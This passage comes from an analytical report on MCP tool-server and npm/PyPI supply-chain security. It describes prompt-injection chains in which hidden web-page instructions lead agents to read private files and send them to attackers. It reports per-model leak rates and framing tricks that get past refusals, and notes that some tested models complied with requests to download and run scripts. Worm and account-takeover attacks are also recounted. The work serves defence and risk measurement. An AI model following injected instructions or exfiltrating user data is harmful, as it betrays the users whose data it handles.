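The 3,056 is therefore a projection, not a count from a real company. Neither summary gives the number of companies or employees Clutch examined, how it chose them or how it detected the servers. The two decimal places are too precise for a figure whose sample is unknown. Companies with many programmers probably have higher rates than, say, restaurant chains.

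Clutch also found that 86% of the servers ran locally and 38% were unofficial. The first figure seems to conflict with Glama's finding that users prefer remote servers, but the two may describe different people. Developers often run programs on their own machines, while other users may find that too complicated. A survey of nearly 100 technical leaders by the software company Zuplo, summarised by Nordic APIs, found that most users had between two and seven servers configured. Technical leaders may use more servers than most employees.

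None of these surveys gives *n* for a single server. A company with 3,056 installations could have 1,000 copies of one server, or one copy each of 3,056 different servers. A useful survey would report how many employees run each named server and version.

### Servers open to the internet

Researchers can count some remote servers by scanning the internet for programs that answer MCP requests. An open server puts its operator's data at risk even if nobody regularly uses it, so the number of running servers matters more for this risk than the number of users.

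TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 servers in July 2025 that required no login and didn't encrypt their traffic. More than 90% of the 1,402 tools they offered could read directly from a data source. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raised the count to 1,467, including 70 with a tool for running database commands. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported that a Bitsight scan found roughly 1,000 servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported 1,862, and all 119 that Goldberg checked by hand listed their tools without a login.

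The largest of these scans is Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, which found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses by 28 April 2026. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000. Censys began scanning only on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet.

| Scan | Servers found | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, July 2025 | 492 | Servers with no login and no encryption |
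| Bitsight, December 2025 | About 1,000 | Servers with no authorisation |
| TrendAI, update | 1,467 | Exposed servers, mostly using the old SSE connection method |
| Goldberg | 1,862 | Servers reachable from the internet |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Services that answered MCP requests |

The scans cover different groups of servers, so the table can't show how fast the number of open servers is growing. About 84% of the servers in TrendAI's update used SSE, while 89% of those Censys found reported the protocol version that replaced SSE. This suggests the two scans found largely different servers.

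Censys's count also includes many near-duplicates. Of the 12,520 services, 5,336 had the same set of tool names as at least one other, and one address hosted 177 services. Some of the most alarming results may be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A server called `prod-corp-mcp-server` seemed to reveal a company's access keys, but Censys concluded that the keys were probably fake.

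Of the services Censys found, 11,379 listed at least one tool to a stranger. About 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`, which suggest that anyone who can call them could control the computer. Censys read the lists but never called the tools. Some servers may require a login before a tool will run, so the number a stranger could misuse is probably well below 11,379.

### Fake servers that act at launch

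Some installations don't appear in download counts or internet scans. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two malicious tool servers that users had to copy directly from GitHub. They posed as tools for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).

The malicious code ran as soon as an agent started the server. In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, it began downloading an encrypted program about 18 seconds after launch, before the agent had called any tool. Asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped it. The malware included a password stealer and a program that replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own.

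The attackers also manipulated the signs that people use to judge popularity. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the campaign's projects, and 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot made 99.6% of the code changes, which kept the projects looking active. One of the campaign's projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

The replacement addresses had received about $49,900 since February, at mid-November prices. That total doesn't show how many victims there were, because one person may have lost most of it and others may have lost passwords instead of money. It also can't be attributed to the two tool servers alone. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the wider operation had 36 live projects on GitHub, and Apiiro published no victim count for any of them.

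## How risk grows when one agent connects to several servers

The surveys above suggest that people who use tool servers usually run more than one. Each extra server can bring its own flaws. It can also give the agent an ability that is dangerous when combined with one it already has, and this second risk grows faster with each server added.

### The chance of at least one flawed server

Suppose each server has a probability *p* of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent. All *k* servers are then sound with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

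**P(at least one flawed) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each server independently has a 7.6% chance of containing a high-severity weakness, the corrected rate for the official MCP registry, then the chance that an agent connects to at least one such server is 14.6% with two servers, 32.6% with five and 54.6% with ten.

Assuming that flaws are independent is unrealistic, partly because servers share libraries. If five servers are flawed only when the library they share is flawed, the chance of having at least one flawed server stays at 7.6%. If their flaws never coincided, the chance would be 5 × 7.6%, or 38%. Any other pattern gives a chance between these limits. Compared with independent flaws, shared libraries therefore make it less likely that a user has any flawed server, but more likely that several are flawed at once.

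Many users also install the same popular servers. If everyone installed the same five, the share of users with at least one flawed server would be either 0% or 100%, not 32.6%.

Users also don't choose servers at random. In the registry census, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a high-severity finding before correction, compared with 11.1% overall. If the same correction applies to both groups, *p* is about 5.1% for popular servers, and the chance that at least one of five is flawed falls to 23%. Differences in risk between users also lower the share who have a flawed server. If half of users chose only sound servers and the other half faced a *p* of 15.2%, the average would still be 7.6%, but only 28% of people with five servers would have a flawed one.

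### How two sound servers make an unsafe pair

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case from Snyk Labs. An agent connects to one server that fetches web pages and another that converts files, including local ones, into formatted text. The user asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opens a private file with the second server and sends the contents to the attacker. Each call looks valid on its own, so a scanner that checks one server at a time would find nothing wrong.

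Let *a* be the share of servers that read outside content, *b* the share that can send data or run commands, and *u* the share that can do either. For *k* servers chosen at random, the probability of having at least one of each kind is:

**P(unsafe combination) = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ − (1 − b)ᵏ + (1 − u)ᵏ**

The two subtracted terms are the chance of having no reader and the chance of having no sender. Both include the case with neither, so the last term adds that case back once.

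Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, provide numbers for an example. They studied 1,360 servers, of which 128 had a tool that reads outside content, 96 had one that can send data out, and four had both. So *a* is 9.4%, *b* is 7.1% and *u* is 220 ÷ 1,360, or 16.2%. For five servers:

**1 − 0.6100 − 0.6935 + 0.4138 = 0.1103, or 11%**

The chance of an unsafe combination is 1.8% with two servers and 32% with ten, an increase by a factor of about 17. Over the same range, the chance of having a flawed server increases by a factor of less than four.

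An attacker who wants private data also needs a tool that can read it. If one of the servers has to supply that tool, the chance falls to about 4.5% for five servers and 21% for ten. Coding agents can usually read files without any server, so the higher figures, which leave out this requirement, are a better guide for them.

### What counts as a dangerous ability

These results depend heavily on how researchers decide what a tool can do. Zhao and colleagues, whose study was originally titled *Mind Your Server*, set a strict standard. A language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools, and three reviewers checked its answers, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then had an agent call the tools to see whether they worked as described, and confirmed 1,062 of them (8.7% of the original 12,230) on 370 servers. The true share is probably higher, because about 30% of the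 servers needed accounts that the team couldn't easily get.

Li and colleagues scanned 2,562 servers using a much looser standard, counting functions in the code whether or not an agent could call them. They found network functions in 56% of servers and file functions in 24%. At those rates, five servers drawn at random would include both kinds 73% to 75% of the time, depending on how many servers have both. The example used a different pair of abilities, but most of the gap between these figures and 11% probably comes from the looser standard.

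Blanco (2026), in *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas*, reports a newer count of 1,384 tools on 28 servers, including 239 tools that read outside content, 384 that act on something and 59 that do both. Half of the servers had both kinds of tool, compared with 0.3% (four of 1,360) in the stricter study. Blanco's servers are larger, with about 49 tools each, compared with nine in the stricter study. Blanco also classified tools by their names and arguments, so a tool called `search` that takes a `query` would count as both a reader and an actor, even if it only searches.

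A tool that can run any command is risky even without other tools, because it can fetch a web page, read a file and send the file away. *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools on internet-facing servers that could run commands without any access controls.

### Pynt's 92%

Pynt (2025), which sells API security software, published the best-known figures on combined risk. It put the risk at 9% for one server, 36% for two and more than 50% for three. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* gives 92% for ten.

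Yosef, in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, checked 281 popular servers for two traits. Of these, 72% had a sensitive ability, from basic file operations to control of a cloud service, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as emails or web pages. The 9% with both traits counted as high risk. The figures therefore describe how often a set of servers has the traits that make an attack possible. But VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* presented them as the chance of being exploited, and Pynt's own pages also use the phrase "exploitation risk".

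The calculation behind the curve is unclear. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that Yosef didn't disclose the formula. Pynt's percentages for several servers also don't follow from its percentages for single servers.

| Servers | Independent draws at 9% | Combination formula with Pynt's shares | Upper limit | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 26% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 39% | 52% |
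| 5 | 38% | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 100% | 92% |

Every risky combination needs a server that accepts untrusted input. If each server has a 13% chance of accepting it, the chance that a set includes such a server is at most 26% for two servers, 39% for three and 65% for five, however the servers' traits are related. Pynt's figures for all three sizes exceed these limits, so they can't describe sets drawn at random from its 281 servers.

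Pynt may have used real setups in which servers that read email or web pages are more common. It says that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk", which sounds like a count of actual systems. Pynt may instead have assumed a flat risk of 22% per server, which gives 53%, 71% and 92% for three, five and ten servers, within a point of its figures. 22% is also the sum of 13% and 9%, though adding them would count the servers with both traits twice. But a flat 22% would give 39% for two servers, not 36%, so this explanation is only a guess.

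Yosef also showed that such an attack can work by using a Gmail message to make Claude Desktop run code. This supports Pynt's general warning about combining servers, but the 92% figure shouldn't go into a risk estimate until Pynt explains it.

### From possible paths to real attacks

An attack path exists when an agent has the necessary tools, but the attack succeeds only if the model uses them as the attacker wants. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), for example, counts a leak only when protected data reaches a destination the attacker controls.

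Many paths turn out not to be real risks when someone inspects them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 ClawHub skills and kept the 651 that matched none of ten dangerous patterns on their own, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% matched a pattern. After reviewing 200 matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks.

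That leaves about 4% of pairs, if matches for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. A person with ten such skills has 45 pairs, so about two would be risky on average. The estimate relies on one human reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) found a similar drop for dangerous data flows within single servers. Its tool reported 549 candidates, and manual review confirmed 118 paths. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) did no such manual review, and its "exploit chains" are weaknesses that occur together in the same project.

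Zhao and colleagues tested whether paths lead to successful attacks. They built ten chains from popular tools, put hidden instructions where the first tool would read them, and let the Cursor agent run without asking for approval. They tried each chain ten times. Nine of the ten leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed combined tools for reading web pages, work plans and a music collection. The model rarely connected such unrelated tools, so a formula that counts every pairing of a reading tool with a sending tool as usable overstates the risk.

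The model made a larger difference. The table includes the team's tests of one chain with several models and applications, along with tests from 2026.

| Test | What the model faced | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Hidden instructions in a web page | GPT-5 | 0 of 75 leaked data |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
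| Zhao and colleagues | The same | DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | A direct request to download and run a script | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 9 tried to do both |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 9 tried only to download it |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 9 tried either |

The tests by Wang and colleagues measure obedience to a user rather than resistance to an attacker. They also show that the skills didn't cause the compliance. In a control with six other models, 17 of 18 responses complied with no skills present, compared with 11 of 18 with the risky pair present. When the researchers instead hid instructions in material for Claude models, no forbidden action occurred in 27 trials with outlined skills or in 17 trials with real skills and a planted file.

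An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the attacks were poorly worded. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested six models on instructions to leak a secret. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused every openly worded attack. When the researchers described the same leak as a required integrity signature or a routine setting, their strongest wordings worked every time. They estimate that an attacker who tries three wordings would succeed about 96% of the time against a model that had seemed safe. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in tool results succeeded 43% of the time in a test system with six cooperating agents.

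Connecting an agent to several servers can also spread secrets when nobody is attacking. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) connected five models, including GPT-5.4, to eight servers and planted fake passwords and keys in the data. In some tasks, the models had to produce a summary, report or script that didn't need the secrets. They still mishandled the secrets in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, mostly by copying them somewhere new. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route the data took, and routes that began in a web browser had some of the highest rates. Many of the copies stayed on the same computer, so these failures to contain a secret did not necessarily leak it to an outsider.

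There seem to be no published success rates for such chains with the models released in autumn 2026. The results above support using a range of success rates rather than a single rate for all agents.

### Limits on what connected servers can do together

An agent with three readers and two senders has six reader-sender pairs. Removing one sender leaves three pairs, and moving both senders to a separate agent leaves none.

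Based on the shares in Zhao and colleagues' study, ten random servers on one agent have a 32% chance of including an unsafe combination. If the user splits them at random between two agents, five each, the chance that either agent has one falls to about 21%. If the user instead puts all the readers on one agent and all the senders on the other, only a server that both reads and sends is still a problem, and the chance of having one among ten is about 3%.

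That calculation assumes that the agents don't exchange text or files. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested a six-agent system in which malicious instructions passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, so separate agents protect much less well if they communicate.

Other limits apply within a single agent. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the application check a server's signed credentials and give it a fixed list of permitted tools before the first call. This removes tools that the user doesn't need, but an attacker could still combine a permitted reader on one server with a permitted sender on another. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes systems that could block such combinations:

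- Progent and AgentSpec enforce rules on the agent's actions while it runs. In Progent, a language model can draft the rules from the user's request.
- IPIGuard has the agent plan its tool calls before it starts, then restricts it to that plan.
- CaMeL keeps untrusted data separate from the instructions that decide which tools run.

These designs are consistent with Rahman and Kim's finding that limiting where data can go, or isolating risky abilities, worked better than relying on the model to detect an attack. Asking the user to approve each call is a weaker safeguard. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data, in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approved everything automatically.

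Most evidence so far concerns blocked actions, and none of these studies counted the paths in real installations before and after a limit was applied. In *MCPHunt*, detailed instructions to the model cut the rate of mishandled secrets to as little as 0.3%, with 80.5% of tasks still completed, but the effect varied between models and general reminders did little. A guard that tracked secrets as they moved between tools also reduced their spread in a small pilot with one model. Both measures made the agent less likely to use the paths without removing any of them.

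Wang and colleagues came closest to counting removed paths. When they turned off their scanner's check for outgoing network access, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%. Blocking that access for most skills might remove most of the flagged pairs, but many skills would stop working, and nobody has tested the change on real users.

They also propose a check that runs when someone installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. It would block the most serious new combinations and warn about the rest. At the rates they measured, a person with ten individually safe skills would have about ten flagged pairs, about two of which would be real risks. With so many false alarms, users might learn to ignore the warnings.

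## Account rules, quarantine and install-script limits at npm and PyPI

Most limits on what an agent's tools can do together remain untested in real use, but npm and PyPI have been tightening their rules since 2022 while under attack. The weakest evidence that these rules work is adoption counts, which show only how many people use a measure. Before-and-after figures are stronger because they show whether attacks became rarer, though something else may have changed at the same time. The strongest evidence would be a comparison with similar packages that didn't have the measure, but no such comparison seems to exist for any of the measures below.

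### Two-factor login

Account takeovers typically start with a weak or reused password, according to PyPI (2023). Two-factor login blocks these attacks because the password alone no longer gives access.

GitHub, which runs npm, began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) for package maintainers in stages during 2022, starting with the packages that have the most dependents. GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced the requirement for the top 100 packages on 1 February, and *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced it for the top 500 on 31 May. From 1 November, according to GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022), it covered every package with more than 1 million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

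PyPI initially planned to require two-factor login only for the top 1% of projects by downloads. It then extended the plan to every maintainer, reasoning that an attacker needs to compromise only one of a person's dependencies, popular or not. The final step came on 1 January 2024, when PyPI began requiring two-factor login for all users who upload files (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*).

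Phishing can still succeed. In 2025 an attacker used phishing emails to take over four PyPI accounts and uploaded two releases of the `num2words` package, as Fiedler reported on PyPI's blog. An attacker can use a fake login page to collect a one-time code along with the password, then use both immediately. Passkeys and hardware keys prevent this because they work only on the real site. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant method.

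### The fall in PyPI malware

Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports counts by the security company ReversingLabs. The company detected 1,575 cases of malware on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a fall of 43%. Its total for all registries rose 73% to more than 10,000, with about 90% on npm. ReversingLabs links the drop on PyPI to measures such as two-factor login and trusted publishing, and suggests these measures are driving attackers to registries with weaker controls.

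These figures are weak evidence that two-factor login works, because PyPI required it throughout both years and the figures include no earlier period for comparison. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new projects, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and an attacker can turn on two-factor login for a new account.

Malware counts also vary greatly for other reasons. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) gives about 27,000 removed projects for 2021 and 12,000 for 2022. That fall is larger than the one in 2025, and PyPI did not generally require two-factor authentication in either year.

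Attackers moving away from PyPI could explain only about a seventh of the increase elsewhere, even if all 684 cases that disappeared from PyPI had moved to other registries. ReversingLabs' figures imply that malware on those registries rose by about 4,900 cases.

### A possible test around npm's threshold

npm's threshold would allow a better test. In November 2022, a package with 1.05 million weekly downloads came under the rule, while one with 950,000 and few dependents didn't, although attackers probably found them about equally attractive. Researchers could follow packages in a narrow band on each side and count account takeovers. If takeovers were clearly rarer just above the threshold, the rule would be the most likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. No published study appears to have used it on npm's rule.

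The comparison would need to account for packages below the threshold whose maintainers also use two-factor login. The rule applies to people, so a maintainer with packages on both sides of the threshold has to use two-factor login for all of them. Others below the threshold may have turned it on voluntarily. GitHub had also begun enrolling all npm publishers in a separate login check in December 2021, so the study would measure only the additional effect of the stricter rule.

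A larger problem is that takeovers are rare. If attackers took over 1% of the packages just below the threshold within three years, and the rule halved that rate for packages just above it, a study would need about 4,700 packages on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. npm probably has far fewer packages that close to the threshold.

Attacks also come in clusters. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that attackers compromised 1,654 established npm packages between April 2023 and September 2026 in only 33 incidents. Packages hit by the same incident aren't independent cases, so the study would need an even larger sample.

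### Tokens, trusted publishing and provenance

A program that publishes releases automatically can't respond to a login prompt, so it usually uses an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the token can publish with it until it expires or the owner revokes it.

Trusted publishing lets maintainers publish packages without a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which source code repository and build workflow may publish the package. A build workflow is a series of automated steps that test and package the code, often on the GitHub Actions service. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry compares this statement with the maintainer's registration and, if they match, issues a credential that soon expires. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the feature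 to April 2023 on PyPI and July 2025 on npm.

Provenance uses the same identity to sign a record of the source code and workflow that produced a release. It dates to 2023 on npm and 2024 on PyPI, according to McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Provenance doesn't stop an attacker from uploading a release, but its absence can be a warning. GitHub reports that people investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing.

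A signature also remains useful outside the registry. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) points out that many companies install from their own copies of packages, where the registry's account rules give no protection. Anyone can still check the signature on a copied package.

Most of the evidence for both measures consists of adoption counts, which depend heavily on the packages included:

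- On PyPI, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. More than 20% of that year's uploads came through it, and 17% had a signed record.
- *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest release of each package in four registries, including npm and PyPI. Between 2.0% and 6.6% had a signed record, depending on the registry.
- Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but considered only packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

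A project that adopts trusted publishing can still have an old token that works. Attackers published four malicious versions of `ultralytics`, an image-recognition package on PyPI, in December 2024. According to Santos-Grueiro, they published the first two through the project's own workflow and the other two with a token that nobody had revoked. npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, let projects refuse token uploads. In the study, 18 of the 26 crates.io packages that used trusted publishing had turned this setting on.

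### How Shai-Hulud spread

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads itself) on npm. The attackers began by publishing infected versions of packages from compromised maintainer accounts. When someone installed one, npm automatically ran its installation script, which searched the computer for npm tokens and other credentials. If the script found a token with publishing rights, the worm could also infect that person's packages and spread to the computers of people who installed them.

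npm had required two-factor login for its most used packages for almost three years, but it still let automated workflows publish with tokens that skipped this step. Trusted publishing was two months old on npm and optional. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

A second wave followed in November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that this version of the malware targeted build systems, stole a wider range of credentials and could destroy data. ReversingLabs counted more than 1,000 compromised packages across the two waves.

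The table shows what GitHub changed at npm after the first wave.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Tokens last 90 days at most, and 7 by default |
| 5 November 2025 | Nobody can create classic tokens, an older type |
| 9 December 2025 | Existing classic tokens stop working, and login sessions last two hours |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can require a person to approve each release with two-factor login |
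| June 2026 | High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code |
| July 2026 | Installation scripts need approval |
| 31 July 2026 | Tokens that skip two-factor login can no longer change maintainers or create other tokens |
| January 2027 (planned) | These tokens can no longer publish directly |

The token changes came too late for the second wave. GitHub planned to revoke all classic tokens on 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025), but revoked them on 9 December (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). PostHog, one of the companies affected, dates the attack on it to 24 November. Revoking the tokens on the planned date might have limited the damage, depending on how many of the stolen tokens were classic ones.

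GitHub also weakened its planned limit on token lifetimes. Its September plan limited publishing tokens to seven days, but heise online's *After major attack* reports a maximum of 90 days, with seven as the default. A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime stays valid for another 45 days on average if it lasts 90 days, and 3.5 days if it lasts seven. Neither limit stops a worm that uses tokens immediately, but a shorter lifetime helps against attackers who save stolen tokens for a later campaign, as GitHub warns some do.

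The most important remaining gap is that, until January 2027, a thief can still publish malware with a stolen npm token that bypasses two-factor authentication (2FA). GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes restrictions that stop anyone from using these tokens to change accounts.

Attacks continued in March 2026, when an attacker published two malicious versions of `axios` from its lead maintainer's account. Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* reports that on 17 June attackers compromised 57 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, and published more than 286 malicious versions.

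### Attacks through a project's own workflow

The best argument for the new rules is that many attacks use only a stolen token. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from attacks with stolen credentials, and refusing token uploads would have stopped 20 of them. In the other 21, the attackers had taken over the maintainer's whole account and could have changed the setting.

Attackers can instead take over the build workflow, and GitHub confirms that recent attacks often start there. In a common version, an outsider proposes a change to a project, and a badly configured workflow runs the outsider's code with access to the project's credentials. In another version, the attacker plants files in storage that the release workflow later uses. A malicious release made this way can have valid provenance because the project's own workflow built it.

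Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through each project's own trusted publisher. That is 2.8% of the 4,229 malicious versions in the study, but the data begins more than two years before npm had trusted publishing, so the recent share must be higher.

The token rules still help even though attackers also use workflows, because breaking into a workflow requires a flaw in that particular project and using a stolen token doesn't. But a project that adopts trusted publishing also needs to secure its workflow, and provenance doesn't prove that a release is safe.

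GitHub made two changes to workflows in June 2026. A standard component no longer downloads outsiders' code by default in the situations attackers most often exploit, and less trusted workflows can no longer alter shared storage. GitHub lists the attacks these changes block but gives no figures on whether attacks fell.

Requiring a person to approve each release may work better, since an attacker who controls the workflow would still need the maintainer's second factor. However, maintainers have to turn this on, and it works only if they notice a problem with the release.

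### Quarantine and faster removal

Before 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with suspicious projects mainly by deleting them. Deletion is almost impossible to reverse, so they had to be sure that it was warranted. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes quarantine, which hides a project from installation programs and prevents its owner from changing it. An administrator can later restore or delete the project.

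PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one, whose owner had broken a rule against obfuscated code and then fixed the violation. The others were apparently bad enough to delete, so administrators seem to have quarantined few projects by mistake. The count doesn't show how many people the quarantines protected.

PyPI planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports, for example from two trusted researchers. In 2026, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of two established packages, `litellm` and `telnyx`.

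| Step | `litellm` | `telnyx` |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| Who imposed the quarantine | Administrators | Automatic system |

The automatic system took longer, perhaps because it has to wait for several reports. `litellm` is very popular and received 13 reports, so the two cases aren't a fair comparison of people and software.

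Even a fast response leaves many users of a popular package exposed. People and programs downloaded the malicious `litellm` versions more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours. At that average rate, quarantining them an hour earlier would have prevented about 47,000 downloads, though not necessarily as many infections.

In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. These times don't include the period before anyone reports the malware, which was more than half of the total time for `litellm`. There is no matching figure for earlier years, but the security company Socket reports that Fiedler, who works on PyPI's security, said malware once stayed on PyPI for months and now disappears within hours or minutes. If that is right, faster removal has cut *d*, the number of days a malicious package stays available, far more than any other measure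 here.

npm scans every new version for malware, and a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts. GitHub's reason is the size of npm, which receives more than 30,000 packages a day. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases daily. A reversible quarantine would make such mistakes less costly, so npm could act on weaker evidence.

### Making installation scripts opt-in

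Version 12 of the npm installer, released in July 2026, skips packages' install scripts unless the developer has approved them. It also no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories or other web addresses without permission, because both can bypass the registry (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

Version 12 also blocks code run through `binding.gyp`, a file that makes npm build part of a package during installation. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that a series of attacks called Miasma used this file to run malware without listing any script, so scanners that checked only listed scripts missed it.

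Limits on install scripts should break few packages, since Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 2.2% for the share of npm packages that declare such scripts. But those packages include popular tools such as Playwright, which controls web browsers. By default npm prints a warning and finishes the installation, so some packages fail only when the program runs. A developer in a hurry might respond by approving every script.

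The change is likely to help because, according to Gooding, almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. But no published figures compare attacks before and after July 2026, and the new default protects only people who use version 12. Attackers can still put malware in a package's ordinary code, which runs when a program loads the package, or take over a package whose scripts the developer has already approved.

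If researchers could see which installations contacted the attackers' server during the next worm attack, they could compare infection rates between users of npm 11 and npm 12. Careful developers may upgrade sooner, so the researchers would have to compare people with similar habits, such as developers at the same company.

### What applies to tool servers and skills

Local tool servers on npm and PyPI get these protections automatically. The official MCP registry does no malware scanning and relies on its ownership check for server names. Anyone who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can publish under names linked to that account, so the registry depends partly on GitHub's login rules. ClawHub blocks malicious skills, which is closer to PyPI's quarantine, but it leaves suspicious skills available.

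Stronger account rules would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` or the main ClawHub campaign, because the attackers published from their own accounts. Provenance could have shown where the `postmark-mcp` code came from, but not that its author was dishonest. Faster removal would have been more useful, since the malicious version was available for up to eight days.

Limits on installation scripts also provide less protection for tool servers than for other packages. People install a tool server so that an agent can run it, so malicious code can execute then instead of during installation. The backdoor in `postmark-mcp` was in the server's ordinary code, and the fake trading servers that Apiiro found began their attack at launch.

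Most of these measures protect the process of publishing or installing a package, and a remote server may involve neither.

| Measure | Local server from npm or PyPI | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login at the registry | Protects the account that publishes the code | Protects the listing, but not the computer running the server |
| Trusted publishing | Removes the stored upload token | Could protect changes to the listing only |
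| Package provenance | Shows which workflow built the package | Doesn't show which code the operator is running |
| Quarantine | Stops new installations | Could hide the listing, but existing connections would still work |
| Installation-script limits | Block scripts until the user approves them | Don't apply, because the user installs nothing |

To protect people already connected to a malicious remote server, the application itself would have to block the server's address, for example by checking a shared list before each connection.

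## Release delays and publication checks, replayed on past attacks

On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a stolen npm account to publish two malicious versions of `axios`, which has more than 100 million downloads a week. npm removed both within three hours. An installer set to refuse versions less than a day old would not have fetched them. This setting, called a release delay or cooldown, is free to turn on, but it helps only if somebody finds the malware before the delay ends.

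### How attackers reached `axios` and `litellm`

Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the maintainer's account of the theft. About two weeks earlier, the attackers had posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace filled with fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video call, during which the maintainer saw a message that some software was out of date. The supposed update was a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) notes in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the npm account had two-factor login. This didn't stop an attacker who controlled the maintainer's machine.

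| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | A helper package called `plain-crypto-js` appears on npm |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attacker publishes `axios` 1.14.1, which installs a new version of the helper |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes `axios` 0.30.4; outsiders detect the attack, and the attacker deletes their reports |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes marking the versions as unsafe and contacts npm |
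| 03:15 | npm removes both `axios` versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes the helper package |

The code of `axios` 1.14.1 itself was unchanged from the previous version. The malware came from the helper, whose installation script downloaded a trojan for Mac, Windows or Linux. Heffner reports in *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (2026) that the first infection came about 89 seconds after publication. Even a much faster removal would therefore have been too late for some users.

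Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the `litellm` attack a week earlier to a campaign that had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of `litellm` installations during the attack fetched the latest version because the user hadn't specified an exact version. That helps explain its 119,000 downloads.

### A one-day delay against 41 malicious releases

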